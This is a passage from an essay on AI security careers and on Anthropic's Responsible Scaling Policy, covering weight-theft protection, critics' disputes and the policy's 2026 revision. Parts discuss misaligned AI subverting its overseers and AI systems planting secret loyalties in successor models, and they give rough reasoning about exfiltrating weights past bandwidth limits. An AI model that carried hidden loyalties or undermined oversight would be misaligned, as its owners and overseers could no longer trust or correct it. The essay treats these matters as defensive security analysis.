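She also gave reasons to doubt the list. A superintelligent AI might get past any defence, and the work might prove too hard or too expensive. Better security might also concentrate power among the owners of the best models, or prompt a rival to attack an owner whose model it can't steal. Chaver called these views reasonable and did not try to refute them one by one. Her case rests mainly on how few people do the work.

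She estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced work on the five problems with the largest risks in mind, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time. About 30 to 40 of them had worked on preventing the theft of weights and algorithms, and between one and five had worked on rogue deployments. She counted by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each were involved, and she probably missed some independent and unpublished research.

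Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast demand for more than 25 specialists, and plausibly more than 75, in the period to 2029. On Chaver's numbers, the field had already passed 25, even at 40 full-time equivalents. Whether it had passed 75 depends on whether one counts people or full-time equivalents.

The comparison is rough. The forecast was about how many security experts employers would want for jobs in AI and biosecurity, while Chaver counted people of any background who had contributed to work on five AI problems, two or three of which the 2019 post barely covered. Demand could be much higher than her count. In March 2025, 91 of the 825 listings on the 80,000 Hours job board (11%) were security jobs, but they ranged from junior to senior and some may not have been about catastrophic risk.

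### Who the advice is for now

In 2026, 80,000 Hours renamed the career from information security to AI security. Its review, *AI security*, divides the work into protecting AI from outside attackers, stopping misaligned AI from subverting the people in charge of it, and verifying that companies and governments follow the rules. Biosecurity, which was half of the argument in 2019, has almost disappeared from it. 80,000 Hours gives the path no numbered rank but recommends it "for those with security experience", and says that for readers who have that experience or can gain it quickly, this may be the best thing they can do.

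Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that people already worried about catastrophe would train in security. The advisers now think it is much easier for a security professional to learn about AI than for an AI specialist to learn security, and that the problems are too urgent to wait for beginners. They still suggest some routes for newcomers, such as research fellowships or quickly mastering one narrow subject. But their new emphasis is close to a commenter's 2019 proposal to persuade established security specialists to care about these risks. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* takes the same approach, giving experienced security professionals four months of mostly remote research on AI with expert advisers.

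The evidence that people have changed careers because of all this is anecdotal. One example is the reader of the 2019 post who went to Google. Another is Chaver, who recounts in Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026) that she was a product manager in the technology industry before she became a grantmaker. But she took up security after the funder hired her, and the article is partly a recruitment advertisement. She says she now spends some of her time trying to persuade professionals with the right background to start projects. These accounts don't show how many people changed careers, or how many would have done so anyway.

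The best sign of wider interest in security careers is a change described in *We need non cybersecurity people*, written by someone who has mentored effective altruists on technology careers for several years. The mentor used to reassure security workers that they need not retrain as machine learning researchers. After the community began to pay more attention to security, people often asked how to retrain as security specialists instead. The mentor now warns against an oversupply of them and says that work on AI risk also needs people who understand infrastructure. Chaver's list of the people in shortest supply partly supports this, because it includes engineers who build the systems AI runs on and people who can write technical standards, as well as mid-career security engineers.

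## Anthropic's experience and Karnofsky's revision, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, while he was arguing for security careers, Karnofsky worked with METR on a way to make AI companies take safeguards more seriously. They proposed that each company publish a "responsible scaling policy" made up of if-then commitments. If the company's AI could do a certain dangerous thing, the company would hold the AI back until certain safeguards were in place.

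Karnofsky had hoped that a company with a public target would work harder to reach it, and that regulators would have a worked example to build on. He explained this in 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 and published that October. METR's proposal also allowed a company to continue without the safeguards if reckless rivals were pressing ahead anyway, provided it admitted to its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

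Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs (Anthropic, 2026). A model that could help someone make biological weapons, for example, would need the ASL-3 safeguards, which included stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them later.

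The policy soon created some security jobs. Karnofsky said on the podcast that right after the policy came in, Anthropic's security team said it could not comply without more people, and it got them. This fits his 2023 view that companies left to themselves would spend too little on security.

### What the ASL-3 standard covered

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with such weapons was low. The security standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, most Anthropic employees, and states using broad, untargeted methods.

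The standard excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten other groups of similar ability, so it did not cover the attackers who had worried Karnofsky most in 2023. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. One critic thought the late change suggested that the company had not been meeting the standard as previously worded, though the critic considered other companies' commitments worse.

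Much of the work went into limits on outbound data, which RAND had recommended enforcing in hardware for its SL4. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, a thief would need about 93 days to take a terabyte (eight trillion bits). If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest models could by then handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the stolen model could.

But a limit this tight causes problems for a company with customers. One megabit is about 125,000 characters of text, or about 40 answers of 3,000 characters, and a popular service sends out far more than that every second. The company can give each group of machines its own limit, but a thief who controls ten groups can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in just over nine days. These limits also don't stop someone who reads the weights directly from the hardware and carries them out of the building.

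### Did Anthropic meet it?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought that people with access to the hardware were the problem. In November 2025 he published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which argued that Anthropic had committed itself to stopping corporate espionage teams and probably couldn't. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its espionage team to take the weights, the team could get to the machines and extract them without too much difficulty. He put the chance that any of the three would think this worth the risk within a year at only about 6%, and he didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless.

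Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Karnofsky answered instead that the May 2025 change had put this kind of theft outside the standard. Habryka objected that he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and was confident that almost nobody would take "insiders" to include another company's staff.

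Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. He did not know why the policy referred instead to people with access to the systems that process them. But on his reading, Anthropic had undertaken to stop a data-centre worker who can reach the machines but has no permission to use the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people too, though he was not up on all the details.

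Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of getting around such protections.

Habryka had the stronger argument about wording, because Karnofsky's second answer partly undid his first. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fell short, because that depends on equipment and arrangements they can't inspect. But two years after the company adopted the policy, an employee who worked on it full time and a well-informed critic could not agree on which attackers it covered. Karnofsky took this as further evidence that the policy was too detailed.

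### Ten companies

By then he was also having doubts about treating theft as the main risk. On the podcast he distinguished between confidentiality, which means protection against theft, and integrity, which means protection against sabotage. An attacker might sabotage a model by giving it a secret loyalty, so that it serves someone other than its owner. Karnofsky said that people, "including me", had long emphasised theft of weights as the big risk, and that he was thinking about shifting the emphasis towards integrity.

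He asked listeners to imagine ten companies with similarly capable models. If three of them make theft impossible, a state can still steal from one of the other seven, so the world is hardly any safer. But if an attacker sabotages seven of the ten, the world still has three companies whose AI behaves as it should, which is far better than none.

Suppose each of ten companies has a 90% chance of keeping a determined attacker out, independently of the others. The chance that nobody can steal a model from any of them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. But on average, nine of the ten will escape sabotage.

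| Chance that each company keeps the attacker out | Chance that all ten prevent theft | Average number free of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | 9 |
| 95% | 60% | 9.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9 |

The value of better weight security at one company therefore depends on how secure the others are. If nine companies are perfectly secure, raising the tenth's chance of preventing theft from 50% to 90% also raises the chance that all ten prevent it from 50% to 90%. If the other nine each have a 50% chance, the same improvement raises the chance that all ten prevent it from about 0.1% to 0.2%. This is a good reason for governments to require weight security of every company, as Karnofsky had wanted them to do through licences in 2023. By 2025 he thought Anthropic had been right not to campaign for licensing, because the campaign would have failed and Anthropic would have lost a great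 deal of credibility.

The example assumes that the ten models are about equally good. If one company is six months ahead, protecting its weights keeps the best model from the thief, who can then steal only an older one. Karnofsky's 2023 case was about protecting such a lead. By April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, considered Anthropic's models "very clearly the frontier" (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). If he was right, Anthropic's weights were the ones most worth protecting, at least until its rivals caught up.

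The arithmetic also assumes that security fails independently at each company, which is doubtful because the companies rent from the same cloud providers and buy many of the same chips. At the opposite extreme, one shared weakness decides everything, so with 90% security the attacker gets into either all ten companies or none. The chance of preventing theft altogether then rises from 35% to 90%. The average number of companies free of sabotage is still nine, but the chance that the attacker sabotages all ten rises from one in ten billion to 10%. Protecting integrity is therefore less promising than it looks if companies share weaknesses, and security staff could usefully work on making the companies less alike.

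Karnofsky's argument also depends on people knowing which models are sound. He suggested that a company able to prove its model was free of tampering could win customers from those that couldn't, but he didn't explain how it would prove this. Having three sound models also may not help much if one of the seven sabotaged ones controls an army.

Even so, the ten-company example leaves out an advantage of working on integrity, which is that measures against sabotage might stop both human spies and AI systems. As AI systems take over more of the research at AI companies, they will be in a good position to plant secret loyalties in their successors. Karnofsky noted that many of the measures for confidentiality and integrity are the same, so somebody who had trained to protect weights would not have to start again to work on integrity.

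### Whether sabotage could prevent a race

On the podcast, Wiblin raised the objection that it might be good for AI projects to be easy to sabotage. He cited a paper from people at the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, about what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. As Wiblin described it, China and the United States might hold back from a race if each feared that the other had tampered with its models, or would do so if it pulled ahead. A government that thinks its AI may be secretly loyal to its enemy has a strong reason not to put that AI in charge of its weapons, and better integrity would remove that reason.

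Karnofsky accepted that this could happen. But he also thought it very possible that governments would go ahead anyway, each afraid that the other was about to take the risk. If AI arrives soon, he added, everybody will probably be quite easy to sabotage no matter what security staff do, but making sabotage harder could still help. His answer is reasonable, but both it and the objection rest on guesses about how governments would behave.

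### Other ways to get a model's abilities

Stealing a model is also less useful if there are easier ways to get its capabilities. One is to download a capable model whose developer has published the weights. Another is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. In a second post on the RSP, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic lists distillation among the ways its work speeds up other developers. Limits on outbound data can't prevent distillation, because Anthropic sells its models' answers to customers.

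Neither method fully replaces theft. A distilled model may copy only some of the original's abilities, and outsiders can't collect answers from an unreleased model. The weights therefore matter most to an attacker, such as a state, that wants the very best system, and less to a small group with modest needs.

Karnofsky had come to a similar view about terrorists. He said on the podcast that theft of weights by a lone terrorist was a very small part of the danger from AI-assisted biological weapons. The terrorist would have to steal the weights, fine-tune the model and run it, and anybody with the resources to do that could probably find an easier way.

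### Version 3

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the RSP with a third version that separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company gave three reasons. Tests had not clearly shown whether its models were dangerous, governments had become less interested in regulation, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. To support the last reason, it cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible.

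Anthropic is keeping its ASL-3 protections. It expects that models able to help experts create new biological weapons far worse than past pandemics would need something like RAND's SL4, but this is a recommendation for the industry, not a promise. It also set itself public, nonbinding goals, including ambitious research into new forms of security and central records of its AI development that AI systems would search for signs of misbehaviour by people or other AIs. Mowshowitz reported that a broad improvement in security is due by July 2027, although Anthropic thinks AI capable of automating much of its research could arrive in early 2027.

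Karnofsky, who had led the work on the new version and pushed for it for about a year, published his own account the same day. He called the old policy's effect on security mixed. It had helped Anthropic build up its security staff and capacity, which he thought was good, but it had also concentrated their efforts on protecting weights, and he was no longer sure that this should come first. He took responsibility for having emphasised protecting weights, but wrote, "I still think it is extremely important".

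He worried that the focus on protecting weights had led Anthropic to neglect what he called the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack. He thought the limits on outbound data had been a pretty good bet, but that Anthropic probably met the less demanding reading of the ASL-3 standard even without them. The stricter reading also required that technically skilled employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, a requirement he thought unrealistic in the time available.

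Karnofsky changed his mind most about states. In 2023 he had been fairly hopeful that a few very good people could frustrate even a state. He now thought that if the best-resourced states made the weights a top target, making theft difficult would require extreme measures that a fast-moving company could not adopt in the near term. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company would, within two years, reach the capabilities that called for such protection. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to stop developing AI, perhaps for years, or to restrict its use so heavily that the effect would be similar.

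He did not think Anthropic should do either alone. On the podcast, he had rejected the idea that AI companies all want to slow down and are only waiting for one another. He said some don't believe in the risks and would be delighted to see Anthropic drop out. The old policy also gave the company a bad incentive, since admitting that a model had become dangerous could have forced it to stop. He had felt that pressure himself, although he did not think it had led to unreasonable decisions.

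### The critics

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the old policy, but had still broken promises that people had relied on. He read Karnofsky as saying that the company should not slow down merely because it can't prevent theft, even once AI is doubling the speed of AI research. He feared that Anthropic would spend too little on security without the threat of having to stop. He had seen no reports of serious attempts to steal model weights, but this did not reassure him much, because states might be saving a method that would work only once, or might already have the weights and be keeping quiet.

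There is good evidence that people at Anthropic had encouraged a stricter reading of the policy. Mowshowitz quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, telling a critic that "the security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own". Hubinger later said he had been describing the policy's text and had not meant that the text would never change. Habryka recalled employees telling him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state hackers and would pause if it couldn't. He told them at the time that this was unachievable.

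The old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to reach those capabilities with lowered safeguards. That is a substantial change, even if the old policy was, as Karnofsky describes it, an early draft that was always going to change.

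Some LessWrong commenters also accused Karnofsky of contradicting an earlier report, in which he had described commitments to delay AI "if needed" until safeguards were ready. He replied that the same report discussed escape clauses, and that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. The record mostly supports him. Even Habryka, who criticized the company harshly, said that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him about the policy. Karnofsky did acknowledge that he had changed his mind about the importance of protecting weights.

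Karnofsky's stake in Anthropic is harder to assess. Wiblin said that Karnofsky stood to gain tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars through his wife. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate" and said that people shouldn't trust him, but should consider his arguments and how his views might be distorted. He said he had never cared much about money but didn't expect anyone to take his word for it.

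His new position suits the company, since it removes a requirement that might have stopped it from building its most valuable products. But parts of his case don't depend on trusting him. Anyone can check the ten-company arithmetic, RAND had reached its conclusion about SL5 two years earlier, and Habryka, one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, also thought the company could not keep out state hackers without drastic measures. Outsiders can't check whether protecting the weights took staff away from ordinary security work, because the evidence is inside Anthropic.
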